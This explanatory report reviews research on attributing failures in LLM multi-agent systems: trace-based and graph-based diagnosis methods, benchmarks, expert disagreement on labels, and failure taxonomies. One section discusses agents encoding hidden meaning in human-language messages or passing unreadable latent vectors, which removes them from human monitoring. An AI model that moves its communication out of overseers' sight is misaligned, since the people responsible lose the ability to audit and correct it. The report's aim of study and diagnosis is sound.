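*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a method that turns the log into a graph before looking for the fault. A language model first divides the run into subtasks. For the importer, these might be reading the date, booking transport and reviewing the booking. For each agent in a subtask, the model extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links the subtasks, agents and steps to show which outputs later steps used.

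Next, the model writes a standard for each subtask, which Wang and colleagues call a virtual oracle. It covers the subtask's goal, the conditions it depends on, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result. The standard for the first subtask might require the date to match the delivery date in the supplier's document. The model then compares each subtask's result with its standard, working backwards from the last subtask. If a result falls short, the model looks for agents in that subtask that departed from the standard, and then for the steps where they did so.

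This produces a list of suspects, which might include both the extractor's message and the scheduler's booking. The model then checks whether each suspect received valid input. The scheduler did not, so the search moves back to the extractor, which did. CHIEF has separate rules for agents stuck in a loop. If a planner keeps issuing the same instruction despite repeated error messages, the planner is responsible, but if it tries new approaches and another agent keeps failing to carry them out, the other agent is responsible. CHIEF also discards any error that a later step corrected.

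This is the same backward search that an investigator would make in the importer's trace, except that a language model supplies the contracts afterward. CHIEF replays nothing and relies on the model to judge whether a different output would have prevented the failure.

When CHIEF used DeepSeek-V3.2 and was given the right answer, it named the correct agent in 77 per cent of the short logs and 78 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. It named the correct step in 52 and 29 per cent, respectively. Without the answer, its agent scores fell to 69 and 72 per cent, and its step score on the short logs fell to 46 per cent.

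The graph accounts for only part of this improvement on the 2025 scores. When Bi and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the right answers and had it simply read the logs step by step, it found the correct step in 36.5 per cent of the short logs and 17 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. GPT-4o had scored 25.5 and 7 per cent in the original experiment. If the two teams used DeepSeek in similar ways, CHIEF's procedure added about 15 percentage points on the short logs and 12 on the Magentic-One logs, and the newer model accounts for most of the rest.

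When Wang and colleagues gave the model the graph without the written standards or the screening of suspects, it also did worse, naming the correct agent in 38 per cent of the Magentic-One logs, compared with the 50 per cent they recorded for reading the whole log at once. They think the extra structure may have overloaded the model. The full procedure reached 78 per cent, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a standard for each part and using it to exclude suspects.

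CHIEF had human-written solutions to closely related problems, which the importer would lack. It retrieves these solutions to divide a run into subtasks. Wang and colleagues took them from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied the questions in Who&When, though they excluded the question under investigation. They warn that mistakes in the graph or the standards may carry through to the diagnosis, and say they have not tested CHIEF on failures that build up from several small errors.

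### Learning what a fault looks like

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the fault. A language model converts the text of each step, and the name of the agent that acted, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The network processes this sequence forwards and backwards to take account of what comes before and after each step, and it also compares each step with every other. It then scores each step, raising the score where the run changes abruptly and lowering it slightly for later steps, because later anomalies are often consequences of an earlier mistake.

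Training such a network requires many labelled failures. Zhu and colleagues made them by asking a language model to write new failed runs for existing tasks and state where each error was. This produced 1,564 training runs for the short logs and 2,604 for Magentic-One, all on tasks that did not appear in the test.

StepFinder's first choice was correct in 29.6 per cent of the short logs and 23 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. In the same experiment, the best GPT-4o methods reached 20 and 7.5 per cent. StepFinder took about 0.6 seconds for a short log, compared with 2.9 seconds for the fastest language-model method.

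A ranking is useful even when the first choice is wrong, since an engineer can check the top few. With its settings chosen for this purpose, StepFinder placed the correct step among its first three in 65 per cent of the short logs and 35 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. Three random guesses would succeed about 45 per cent of the time on the short logs, which have few steps, and about 14 per cent of the time on the Magentic-One logs. The gain over chance is about 20 percentage points in both cases, but it saves an engineer much more reading in the longer Magentic-One logs.

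A trained network may not work as well on an unfamiliar system. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained StepFinder and its own network, also called ASCon, on a collection of failures other than Who&When. On new failures from that collection, StepFinder identified the correct step 53 per cent of the time and ASCon 63 per cent. On Who&When, with no further training, they scored 19 and 20 per cent, where random choice would score about 14. An importer with years of labelled failures from one stable pipeline might benefit from this kind of training, but the training would be of little use in the first month after the importer replaced a service.

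ASCon was more useful in combination with a language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the whole log, identified the correct agent in 59 per cent of all the Who&When logs and the correct step in 22 per cent. When Jiang and colleagues also gave it ASCon's estimates of how likely each agent and step was to be at fault, those figures rose to 67 and 43 per cent. Neither system alone had come close to 43 per cent for steps on Who&When, so ASCon and the language model seem to use different evidence.

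### The best scores so far

The next table compares CHIEF and StepFinder with three other methods tested on Who&When. *FALAT*, like CHIEF, uses dependencies between steps to guide its search. The other two, GraphTracer and FAMAS, date from 2025, and Wang and colleagues include them in their comparison. GraphTracer is a language model trained on synthetic failures. FAMAS reruns a failed task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs.

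| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, from Wang and colleagues | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| GraphTracer, as reported by Wang and colleagues | 76.6 | 50.0 | 74.9 | 28.6 |
| *FALAT* (2026), best configuration | 68.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 29.1 |
| StepFinder, from Zhu and colleagues | – | 29.6 | – | 23.0 |
| FAMAS, as reported by Wang and colleagues | 55.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 41.4 |

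FAMAS has the highest step score on the Magentic-One logs, although it is well behind CHIEF and GraphTracer on everything else. It used about 432,000 tokens for each of these logs, against CHIEF's 55,000. Its step score suggests that for long runs, repeating the task can reveal things that a careful reading of one log misses. An investigator can repeat a task only if the system still exists and the repetition is safe, so this method would not suit the lorry booking.

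Newer general-purpose models alone have not solved the problem. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often diagnosed failures no better than GPT-4o. *ReCast* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, read logs from Who&When and TraceElephant step by step. Its first choice was correct in 16 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the set of logs. This is better than the 2025 results but worse than the specialised methods achieve with older models.

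Some published figures are much higher than these because they count near misses. Bi and colleagues report accuracy of up to 77.8 per cent for their method, AgentScope, on the short logs, which have at most ten steps. That figure counts any guess within three steps of the labelled one as correct. In a ten-step log, always guessing step 5 would be counted as correct for seven of the ten possible labels. The same configuration of AgentScope scored 32 per cent on finding the exact step when given the correct answer to the task, and 29 per cent without it.

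Low scores may also reflect arguable labels. Bi and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.1's misses were later steps in the same chain of errors as the labelled step. AgentScope selects the error that best explains the outcome, whereas the Who&When labels generally mark the first mistake. According to *DeFA* (2026), some logs in a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, have more than one acceptable answer, which partly addresses this problem.

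Planting the faults leaves much less room for dispute about the labels, because the experimenters know which step they changed. Bi and colleagues took successful runs, introduced an error into each, and kept 303 in which the error made the task fail. AgentScope still found the exact step only 28 to 35 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 reading step by step found it less than 2 per cent of the time. So disputed labels can't fully explain low scores.

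Planted faults have their own drawbacks. Bi and colleagues introduced some of theirs by editing the log after the run, and an edited log may differ from one that a real failure would leave. The record can also reveal where the errors were planted. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove such data before testing its method on both natural and planted failures.

It also matters whether the method receives the right answer to the original task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds it in most of its experiments, arguing that people debugging real systems often lack it. In the case of the late lorry, the importer would have the right answer because the document gives the correct date. If the complaint were that the scheduler chose a poor carrier, there might be no right answer to supply.

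### Recording what each agent saw

All the Who&When scores come from logs that show what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Suppose the extractor returns "3 June, subject to confirmation", and the software that passes messages between the services cuts this to "3 June". The scheduler then makes a non-refundable booking. In a log of outputs, the scheduler appears to have ignored a warning, but a record of its input would show that the warning never arrived. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably identify the fault from the outputs alone.

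Their benchmark, TraceElephant, published in April 2026, records the inputs as well. They recorded 380 runs of three systems and kept the 220 that failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. A program placed between each system and its language model copied every request and reply. The traces show the instructions, earlier messages and other context that the model received at each step, along with its output and the results of any tools it used. Each trace also comes with metadata about the system, including its design, its code, and its agents' roles, prompts and tools. Researchers can also replay the runs.

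In the main experiment, the investigator was an agent based on GPT-4o. It could view the outputs of all the steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer when ready. Chen and colleagues gave it the right answer to the original task or, for software repairs, the test results. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part contributed.

| What the investigator could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
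|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

With the full trace, the exact scores were 65.9 per cent for the agent and 30.3 per cent for the step, about 12 and 13 percentage points higher than with outputs alone. Chen and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 22 per cent for agents and 76 per cent for steps, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information. That is right in relative terms, but the gains in percentage points are almost equal. An importer who recorded the inputs could therefore expect to identify the right service in about one more failure out of every eight, and the right step in about as many.

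This is a strong argument for recording inputs, because the systems, failures and investigator stayed the same and only the record changed. It also shows how much an interface's value depends on what people log, since the agents exchanged the same messages in every row of the table. But Chen and colleagues point out that inputs may contain private information or proprietary logic, which would be a problem if the importer's three services belonged to three companies.

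Even with a full trace, the investigator missed the exact step more than two-thirds of the time. In Magentic-One, where most failures began early, it found the labelled step in only 8 per cent of failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until something built on it fails, while a late error often produces an obvious contradiction.

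### Replaying the suspects

Chen and colleagues also let the investigator test its diagnoses. It proposed up to three possible faults and described what each suspected step should have produced. The system then ran again up to that step, where the investigator changed the request to steer the agent away from the suspected error. The investigator then checked whether the next three steps went as expected or the old problem came back.

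Averaged over the three systems, replay raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and agent accuracy from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent. The gains amount to about six more correct steps and two more correct agents out of 220 failures. When the investigator did not have the right answer to the task, step accuracy rose from 26.1 to 27.6 per cent.

The small gain probably reflects the limits of this form of replay more than those of replay in general. The investigator could only test faults it had already thought of, so replay could not help when the true fault was missing from its list. It also had to guess what a correct output would look like. It never ran the task to the end, so it could not tell whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

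Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because they found that many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting one step often did not lead to success in a long run. Longer replays also add more random variation from the models and tools. FAMAS deals with random variation by repeating the task many times, which may be why it does relatively well on long logs and takes so much computation.

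### The single-agent scaffold

TraceElephant covers one system with a single agent, SWE-Agent, and two with several, so it seems at first to offer a test of the argument for services. With the full trace, the investigator scored about the same on all three.

| System | Agents | Failures | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | several | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One | several | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
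| SWE-Agent | one | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

But SWE-Agent is a *scaffold* rather than a monolithic model, meaning that software calls a language model repeatedly and runs tools for it. Chen and colleagues treat its planning, orchestration and tool use as separate components and label each failure with one of them. Its trace records steps with their inputs and outputs, as the others do. The investigator was therefore searching a divided system in all three cases.

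The percentages are also hard to compare between systems because the accuracy of random guessing differs. If all components are equally likely to fail, a random guess is right half the time in a system with two components and a fifth of the time in a system with five. The number of steps affects step accuracy in the same way. An accuracy of 64 per cent could be impressive for one system and poor for another, so a difference of three points does not show which is easier to investigate unless the accuracy of random guessing is also known.

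The tasks also differ. SWE-Agent repaired software, where a failed test can help locate the fault, while the others answered general questions. There were only 44 SWE-Agent failures, so one more correct answer would raise the SWE-Agent score by more than two points.

The ranking changes with the search method. When GPT-4o used binary search, it named the correct component in 52 per cent of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with 26 per cent of Captain-Agent's and 38 per cent of Magentic-One's. When it read the traces step by step, it found the correct step in only 7 per cent of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with 22 per cent of Captain-Agent's and 21 per cent of Magentic-One's. The single-agent system looks easier to investigate, harder, or about the same, depending on the method and the score.

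The SWE-Agent results do show that useful traces don't require several agents. Chen and colleagues collected the traces by recording calls to a language model, which works whether the calls come from five agents or one. If the importer used a single model but called it separately to read the date, book the lorry and review the booking, the same program would record all three steps. It would record only one step if the model did everything in one call.

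## How people read the messages: ambiguity and disagreement

A complete trace records what each service wrote, but two careful readers can still understand the same message differently. Suppose that in February the importer receives a document with a delivery date of 3 April. The extractor returns "03/04", the scheduler takes this to mean 4 March, and the lorry comes a month early. The extractor put the day before the month, as Europeans usually do, while the scheduler assumed the American order. Nobody had told either service which order to use, so neither broke a stated rule. An engineer who reads the log can see how the failure happened but may still be unable to say which service was at fault.

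The interface contributed to this failure. A single model that read "3 April" and booked the lorry might have misread the document, but it would not have had to abbreviate the date for another service to interpret.

### What a typed message settles

Programmers avoid this kind of confusion with *typed* messages, whose fields each have a fixed format that software can check. If the importer requires dates in the ISO 8601 order of year, month, day, the extractor must return 2026-04-03, and a program can reject "03/04" before the scheduler receives it. A scheduler that gets 2026-04-03 and books 4 March is clearly at fault, because the required format puts the month before the day.

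Without that rule, testing could easily have missed the problem. Swapping the day and month gives a different valid date only if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 dates a year. If the importer had tested the pipeline on deliveries late in the month, every booking would have been right.

A type check doesn't catch a date that is well formed but wrong. If the extractor misreads 3 April as 8 April, it returns 2026-04-08, which passes. The check would reject 2026-04-31, since April has only 30 days, but a misread digit often produces another real date.

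A typed field can also hide uncertainty. If the supplier's document says "03/04", the extractor has to choose a month, and its guess looks as certain in the log as a date the document spelled out. If the extractor had passed on "03/04" unchanged, the scheduler might have flagged it. The importer could add fields for the original wording and for uncertainty, but would then have to specify what the scheduler should do with an uncertain date.

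*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gives a rough idea of which mistakes a type would catch. It groups descriptions of failures that occurred when agents worked together on tasks such as mazes, ciphers and seating plans. In 78 descriptions, agents gave incomplete information about something's attributes, and required fields would have caught some of these failures. But 64 descriptions concern incorrect counts that an agent stated without confirming, and 34 concern incorrect times of availability. A type would not catch these errors, because the wrong value has the same type as the right one. In another 29, agents assumed that a mapping was correct without checking it, much as the scheduler did with "03/04".

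### How often experts agree

Three people with experience of debugging multi-agent systems labelled the failures in TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.72 for their independent labels of the component at fault and 0.64 for those of the decisive step. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators therefore disagreed about components 28 per cent as much as they would have if their labels had been shuffled at random, and about steps 36 per cent as much.

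The rate of disagreement implied by an alpha value depends on how many answers are possible. If five components were equally likely to be blamed, two random labels would differ 80 per cent of the time, and an alpha of 0.72 would mean that two annotators named different components in about 22 per cent of logs. With 25 equally likely steps, random labels would differ 96 per cent of the time, and an alpha of 0.64 would mean that annotators chose different steps in about 35 per cent of logs. On these assumptions, two experts agreed on the exact step in about 65 per cent of logs, roughly twice as often as the automated investigator matched the final label.

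It is unclear how much data these figures are based on. Chen and colleagues say they divided the traces evenly among the annotators for the first round, but not how many traces more than one person labelled. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases, and a label became final only when all three accepted it. Because the procedure required unanimity, the agreement in the published labels doesn't establish that every failure had only one defensible answer.

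Kim and colleagues (2026) kept their annotators' disagreements in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, published in March 2026, contains 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, the two systems that also produced the Who&When logs. The researchers interviewed candidates from the freelance platform Upwork, had them annotate trial logs, and hired three experts with five, seven and more than ten years of relevant experience. Working separately, the experts examined every step of every log, marked the steps where the agent had acted wrongly, and wrote down why and what it should have done. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a Magentic-One log and about 14 on a CaptainAgent log, for a total of 346 hours.

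All three experts marked 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a randomly chosen other expert had marked it too about 48 per cent of the time. Disagreement between some pairs of experts reached about 60 per cent.

The researchers conclude that many failures have several legitimate attributions. A system can often reach an answer by more than one route, so whether a step was a mistake depends on the route the observer has in mind. In their example, an agent starts by writing code. An analyst who expects the agents to search the web first considers this an error, while another analyst finds it reasonable.

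This is a good explanation for some of the disagreement, but the experts also had a different task from TraceElephant's annotators. They were asked to judge whether each action was correct or incorrect, and to mark every occurrence of a repeated mistake. A strict expert might mark a clumsy web search that didn't affect the result while a lenient one might not, even if both would have named the same cause of the failure. The benchmark's figures also aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with Krippendorff's alpha.

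Harmless mistakes are common in these systems. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. They checked 500 successful debates using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome, and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. If the same is true of Magentic-One, experts who mark every wrong action will mark many that did not cause the failure.

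### Scoring without a single answer

If several answers are legitimate, a method should not get zero for choosing a different one than the annotator did. MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them, and compares this ranking with the one a model produces. The researchers suggest that engineers start with the steps all three experts marked.

Their score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each step in the model's list gets credit according to how many experts marked it, and credit counts for less further down the list. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1.

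Suppose three experts examine the checked pipeline, where the extractor gets the date wrong and the checker misses the error. All three mark the extractor's step, two mark the checker's, and one marks the scheduler's. In the simplest version of the score, each step is worth the number of experts who marked it, and we divide the credit for the step in position *i* by log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1). The best order earns 3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.76. A model that puts the checker first, the extractor second and the scheduler third earns 2 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.39, so its score is 4.39/4.76, or 0.92. The rule of Zhang and colleagues accepts only the earliest decisive error, so under it the same model would score zero for its first choice.

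In and colleagues gave each model the whole log three times and combined its answers into one ranking. The table shows the results for the top five positions, using the simple version of the score.

| Model | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
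| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Most of the models did much better than a random ranking, but o3-mini did no better than random on the CaptainAgent logs by this version of the score. The researchers nevertheless write that every model did substantially better than random. They argue that models had seemed bad at finding faulty steps because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

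The results do not establish this, because the comparison with earlier work changes the models, the labels and the score at the same time. Partial credit would raise the scores even if every failure had one undisputed cause, and it raises them for random rankings too. The researchers could have tested their explanation by checking how often the first step in the same rankings matched a single agreed label. Other evidence suggests that their explanation is incomplete. Bi and colleagues' method found the exact step in only 28 to 35 per cent of logs with planted faults, where the labels leave little room for dispute. The results do suggest that models can produce a useful list of suspect steps, and that the old scores understated this ability.

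Models also disagree with one another. In and colleagues found more disagreement between different models than between repeated runs of one model, and combining models from different families improved the rankings. On the Magentic-One logs, the best single model scored 0.44 and the best combination scored 0.50, using a version of the score that gives extra weight to steps marked by all three experts. *MAESTRO* (2026) similarly reports that language models judging failures can disagree about the details of an attribution even when given the same inputs and definitions. An importer who relies on one model to read the logs might therefore get a different attribution from another model.

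### Naming the kind of failure

People may find it easier to agree on what kind of failure occurred than on which step caused it. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types in three groups: problems with system specification or design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. They developed it from runs of seven systems on more than 200 tasks, working with six expert annotators and repeatedly checking how well the annotators agreed. Agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

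That is higher than any of the agreement figures for steps, but the task was easier in some ways. As In and colleagues point out, MAST describes a whole run, so it does not locate the step. Two engineers could agree that the late lorry was a verification failure but disagree about whether to change the checker's instructions or give it another document. Annotators who helped refine a set of definitions also tend to apply them alike, and someone who learned the definitions from a manual might agree less with those annotators.

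Some failures do not fit a single type. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used MAST to classify three failures by agents that were estimating probabilities for markets. Two fitted well, including a verification failure in which later agents did not check that earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In the third, the agents tried to align their estimates and anchored on a midpoint. This had no clean match, and the nearest type was for agents that interpret the same target differently.

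Pitre and colleagues avoid forcing such choices by allowing several labels per run. They built their taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. To test it, they asked three annotators to describe what went wrong in 200 of those debates before seeing any labels. About 93 per cent of the errors they described fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed types, so it covers most of what people notice on their own.

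The annotators then chose labels from the taxonomy. Their agreement on the Jaccard index, the number of labels two people both used divided by the number that either used, was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed types. These figures are hard to interpret because the index doesn't correct for chance. Nearly 95 per cent of the failed debates involved a failure to recover from a mistake, and 83 per cent involved a problem with how the agents reached consensus. Two annotators who gave every debate those two labels without reading it would score 1.

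### Why experts disagree

Disagreement could come from ambiguous language, missing rules or failures with several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Chen and colleagues cite the ambiguity of natural language as an obstacle to describing what a system did. A type resolves an ambiguity such as "03/04", but people could still disagree over whether the extractor should have queried an odd-looking date unless somebody has written down what the extractor's job includes. In the checked pipeline, where two errors combined, experts who agreed on every message and every duty could still attribute the failure to different steps unless they followed the same rule for picking one.

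Much of the disagreement in MP-Bench probably arose because the experts had no guidance on which approach a system should have taken. The researchers withheld it deliberately to get independent opinions. Even when a log is clear, experts can disagree about whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code, because the answer depends on what the designer wanted. The high agreement on MAST also suggests that shared definitions help.

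The debates studied by Pitre and colleagues provide some evidence that a failure can have more than one cause. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of both the successful and the failed debates, and errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 39 per cent of the successful debates and 38 per cent of the failed ones. The large differences came later. Agents settled on an answer too early in 20 per cent of the successful debates and 71 per cent of the failed ones, and kept to a wrong framing of the problem in 8 per cent of the successful debates and 60 per cent of the failed ones. In many of the failed debates, an agent made a mistake and the others failed to correct it, and an expert could reasonably name either as the cause. But the difference in wrong framing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the label partly restates the outcome. A debate that never abandons a wrong framing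 is very likely to end in a wrong answer.

Pitre and colleagues also compared versions of the system on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Assigning the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Retrieval supplied evidence the agents had lacked, but an annotator reading the log of a failed debate might be unable to tell that evidence was missing, and might well identify the message in which the agents agreed too early as the cause.

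None of these studies compared the three explanations. A researcher could do so by giving two groups of experts the same logs, but only one group a written list of each agent's duties. If missing rules are the main problem, the experts with the list should agree with each other much more than those without it. Rewriting the messages in some of the logs would similarly test the effect of language.

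The disagreement is a fairly small problem for repair. An engineer can start with the step that all the experts marked, try a change, and move on to the other steps if the failure persists. The disagreement is a much bigger problem for assigning blame. If more than half of the suspect steps were each marked by only one expert in three, the company that sold the extractor and the company that sold the checker can probably each find an expert who blames the other.

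### Whether the messages will stay readable

These annotators were all reading human language, but agents may not keep using it in a form that people understand. In a discussion of role architectures, one commenter predicted that AI systems talking to each other in human language would start to encode things in it that a human reader would miss, and that further training would make this worse. Another compared this to lawyers' jargon and suggested that it would depend on how often outsiders had to understand the systems. Drexler agreed that people may not be able to interpret a message just because it is in human language. He also saw strong advantages in replacing words with more expressive *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent meaning.

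Researchers have since built systems that do this. In LatentMAS, introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), only the last agent writes text. Normally, a language model turns its internal numbers into a word or part of a word, adds this to its input and continues. An agent in LatentMAS instead takes the numbers from the model's final layer, adjusts them with a small matrix so that they resemble ordinary input, and feeds them back in, repeating this up to 80 times.

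The agent then passes on its *cache*, the numbers that each layer of the model has stored about everything processed so far. The next agent places this cache in front of its own and continues as if it had done the earlier work itself. The method needs no additional training.

Zou and colleagues tested it on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried a sequential design, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another, and a hierarchical design, in which several specialists report to a summariser. The table shows the average changes compared with the same designs communicating in text.

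| | Sequential | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.8% higher | 4.6% higher |
| Text produced, in tokens | 70.8% less | 83.7% less |
| Speed | 4 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |

The paper's largest gain in accuracy, 14.6 per cent, is relative to a single model. Compared with agents that write to each other, the gain is small and inconsistent. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the smallest Qwen model fell from 89.8 to 88.2 per cent. The savings in time and text are much more attractive. A developer who could run the same agents four times as fast might not keep the messages readable just to be able to investigate an occasional failure. These were small models, though, and the savings might be different in the largest systems.

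The method also requires the two models to have compatible internal structures, because each layer of the receiving model takes over numbers from the corresponding layer of the sender. The importer's three services probably would not be compatible if they were bought from three companies, so messages between companies may stay readable. Vectors are more likely to replace text inside one company's product, where an outside investigator already has the least access.

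If the extractor passes its cache, an investigator also can no longer rule out the scheduler as the source of the wrong date because it never received the supplier's document. The cache contains what the extractor read as well as what it concluded, and the scheduler could have drawn the wrong date from either.

Another system might be able to translate the vectors into words. Drexler thought it reasonable to expect that capable systems could interpret and explain messages between others, whether in words or vectors. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" to LatentMAS that converts an agent's internal steps into text so that people can track errors. They also compared the internal steps with the text that agents wrote for 300 medical questions, and found that the two occupied nearly the same region of the model's embedding space. This suggests that the vectors carry similar kinds of meaning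 to the text, and so that some translation is possible, but it doesn't show that a particular translation is right.

A readable translation would also have to leave a lot out. Under an assumption about how models represent concepts, Zou and colleagues calculate that one internal step in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model can carry as much information as about 471 tokens of text. At that rate, a complete translation of 40 steps could need nearly 19,000 tokens, which would cancel the savings and give the investigator far more to read. The figure measures how much the vectors could carry, and the part that matters to the importer may be a single date. But the translator has to decide which part matters, and if it leaves out a detail that misled the scheduler, the investigator could not easily tell.

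Drexler considered it unwise to rely on such translations. He argued that people need to understand the plans a system proposes more than the processes that produce them, and he was willing to let the models that develop and test proposals exchange messages that people might not be able to interpret. Understanding the plan may be enough for someone deciding whether to approve a booking for 8 June, but an investigator who wants to know why the booking is for 8 June has to look at the process.

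The translator is another AI service that can fail. If it reports that the extractor passed on "8 June", either the extractor or the translator may have made the mistake. To check, the investigator could rerun the extractor until it produced a message that translated as "3 June", then give that message to the scheduler and see whether the booking changed. If the booking moved to 3 June, this would be good evidence that the extractor's original message had caused the failure, even though nobody could read it. It would be weaker evidence that the date in that message was wrong, since the new message might differ from the old one in many other ways.

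## Failures that arise between components

By replacing one service's message and rerunning the rest, an investigator can also test the assumption that each failure comes from a fault in one service. If this assumption holds, correcting the faulty service should remove the failure, and making a service more accurate should never make the results worse. Researchers have tested both predictions on systems of learned components and found that each is sometimes wrong.

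### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a three-part system that captioned photographs. A detector with a 1,000-word vocabulary listed words that seemed to fit the picture. An older, statistical type of language model, which had no access to the picture, turned these words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

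The researchers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the system's captions for 1,000 photographs. They found 57.8 per cent of the captions satisfactory. Workers then corrected the output of one component at a time. They added and removed words on the detector's list, struck out captions that made no sense or read badly, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers judge the new captions.

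| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped about one and a half times as much as improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. The full set of corrections cost 1,850 dollars, far less than building a better reranker to test its effect. This is an advantage of interfaces, because the method requires messages that people can read and correct.

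The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. But a caption that either of two corrections would repair counts twice in the sum, and a caption that needs both doesn't count at all. These two kinds could cancel out, so the similar totals don't show that nearly every bad caption had one faulty component.

Nushi and colleagues give examples of how the components' errors could combine. In one, the caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three components might have kept the blender out of the caption.

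Some corrections helped only when combined with another. When workers corrected only the activities on the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. That drop is only seven captions and may be chance, but the corrections clearly didn't help. The language model often could not make a sensible sentence from the right words, and produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

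In another case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the error, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead. An investigator who tested the detector by correcting its list would see the failure persist and might conclude that the detector was not at fault, although it had made a mistake.

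Even with all three components corrected, 13.1 per cent of the captions were still unsatisfactory. One picture showed a guitar, but the interface allowed only words in the system's vocabulary, which did not include "guitar", so no correction could get the word into the caption.

### Improvements that make the whole worse

The teddy bear caption got worse when people corrected a single message. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether a system can also get worse when developers replace a whole component with a more accurate one. They call a change a *self-defeating improvement* if a model does better on its own task but a later model that uses its output does worse, even after developers retrain the later model on the new output. Without retraining, the later model might do worse only because it was trained on the old output.

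This can happen when two components' errors cancel out. Suppose the importer uses two services to classify each delivery date as firm or provisional, and the scheduler makes a cheap, non-refundable booking only if both label the date firm. Out of 100 documents, 40 have firm dates, which both services always label correctly. Each service mislabels 20 of the 60 provisional dates as firm, but they never mislabel the same one, so the scheduler makes these bookings for all 40 firm dates and none of the provisional ones.

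The first service's provider then releases a new version that makes only 10 mistakes, all on documents that the second service also gets wrong.

| Documents | Actual date | First service, old | First service, new | Second service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | firm | firm | firm | firm |
| 20 | provisional | firm | provisional | provisional |
| 10 | provisional | provisional | firm | firm |
| 10 | provisional | provisional | provisional | firm |
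| 20 | provisional | provisional | provisional | provisional |

The first service's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and the scheduler's falls from 100 to 90 per cent. Retraining the scheduler can't help, because it now receives the same two messages for 40 firm dates and 10 provisional ones. Treating them all as firm causes 10 mistakes, and treating them all as provisional causes 40.

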